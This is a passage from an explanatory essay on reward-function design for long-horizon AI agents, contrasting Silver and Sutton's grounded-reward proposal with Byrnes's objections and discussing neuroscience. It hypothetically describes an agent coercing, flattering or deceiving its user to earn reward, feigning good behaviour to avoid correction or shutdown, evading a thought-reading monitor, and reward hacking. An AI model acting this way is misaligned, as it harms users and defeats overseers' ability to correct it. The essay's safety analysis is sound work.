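The question became more pressing when Silver and Sutton (2025), two leaders of reinforcement learning, proposed giving reward a much larger role in AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI trained mainly on human writing and judgements will run into the limits of human knowledge. They want agents that learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first investment round (*Era of Experience*, 2026).

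Such agents would learn from *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. An expert who scores a cake recipe is only guessing how the cake will taste, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. A health assistant could similarly learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine many measurements into one reward, and adjusting the combination with feedback from the user. For example, a fitness assistant might start with a reward of one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep, and the user's feedback would then change how much each counts.

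| What the user does each day | Original reward | Reward with sleep counted double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 steps, 5 hours' sleep | 17 | 22 |
| 8,000 steps, 8 hours' sleep | 16 | 24 |

At first the assistant pushes the user towards the exhausting routine. The user complains, the network gives sleep more weight, and the assistant changes its advice. Silver and Sutton think designers could often correct bad rewards gradually in this way. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and they suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward long before that. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people would have fewer chances to intervene with agents that act alone for long periods.

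Byrnes agrees that AI will probably develop in this direction, but argues that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved, because adjusting the weights helps only if some setting of them is safe. In the table's example, an agent with enough power could force its user to walk 20,000 steps and sleep nine hours a day, which would earn it 29 points under the original reward and 38 under the corrected one. Neither version gives any value to the user's freedom. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to flatter, deceive or threaten the user into reporting satisfaction.

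The scheme has the same two levels as the framework of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness. But the agents in the grid could not influence how the researchers measured fitness, while an assistant interacts with its user all day and could influence the feedback that shapes its reward.

Gradual correction may also stop working. Byrnes accepts that engineers can keep fixing bad behaviour by changing the reward while the AI cannot do much about it. But an AI that plans well and has long-term goals will foresee the correction and may try to avoid it, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Any long-term goal that people might want to change could lead an AI to do this, whether or not it wants reward for its own sake.

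Limiting the agent to short-term rewards would reduce the danger, but the ability to pursue distant goals is much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain. They and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about whether people would notice a bad reward function while they could still change it. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that people would notice in time if the agent had learned to hide its intentions. Byrnes cannot say how capable an agent would have to be for correction to fail. He also has no solution, although he thinks one probably exists.

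### Could neuroscience supply a better reward function?

Byrnes wants reward-function design to become its own research field. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and the rest on maximising it. He thinks neuroscience has a similar imbalance, with far more work on how dopamine trains the brain than on how the hypothalamus determines what is rewarding.

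The Asterisk essay argues for looking in the brain for training signals, because AI researchers already have good network designs and learning rules but know much less about which signals to train with. The brain is a working example, since its fairly simple innate signals often lead to kindness, even in people clever enough to get away with cruelty. The essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, to borrow the brain's methods rather than copy it exactly.

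Designers might borrow the idea of a reward that depends partly on what an agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses the term "behaviorist rewards" for those that depend only on what is visible from outside. If designers penalise lying with such a reward, the machine in practice loses reward only when it gets caught. Human social rewards seem to depend partly on a person's thoughts, so someone can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover. Designers could give a machine a similar reward if they could read its thoughts reliably enough, but the machine might then learn to think in ways that the reading misses.

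Nobody yet knows which brain circuits produce compassion in humans. Byrnes has only hypotheses, and he says that testing them would probably take enormous brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He guesses that brain-like superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could come sooner or later, so the answer may arrive too late to guide its design.

Human reward circuits also produce cruelty and addiction. In the rodent hypothalamus, some groups of cells control aggression and others control parenting. Byrnes replies that programmers could strengthen some drives and weaken others to avoid harmful behaviour, whereas evolution did not adjust them for that purpose. But drives may be hard to separate. Even in the grid world, which had only food and water, only a narrow range of penalties for thirst worked well. A reward function with more compassion and no desire for status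 would be untested in any animal.

Even an exact copy of the brain's reward system might not be safe in a machine. Human instincts developed among people of roughly equal strength, who could punish each other. Drugs show how badly the reward system can fail when exposed to something new, and a superintelligent machine would encounter many new things, including some it had created itself.

Finally, current AI systems may be too different from brains for this research to apply. Byrnes thinks that language models behave fairly decently mostly because they imitate human text, not because their reward was well chosen. He expects a more brain-like kind of AI to replace them. The Asterisk essay concedes that if language models turn out to be sufficient, his theory will have little to offer AI safety. But reward hacking shows that the choice of reward already matters for language models. Developers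 today can probably use the grid-world result rather than the anatomy of the hypothalamus. That result is that a reward should be judged by the behaviour it produces in a particular learner, not by how closely it resembles the goal.
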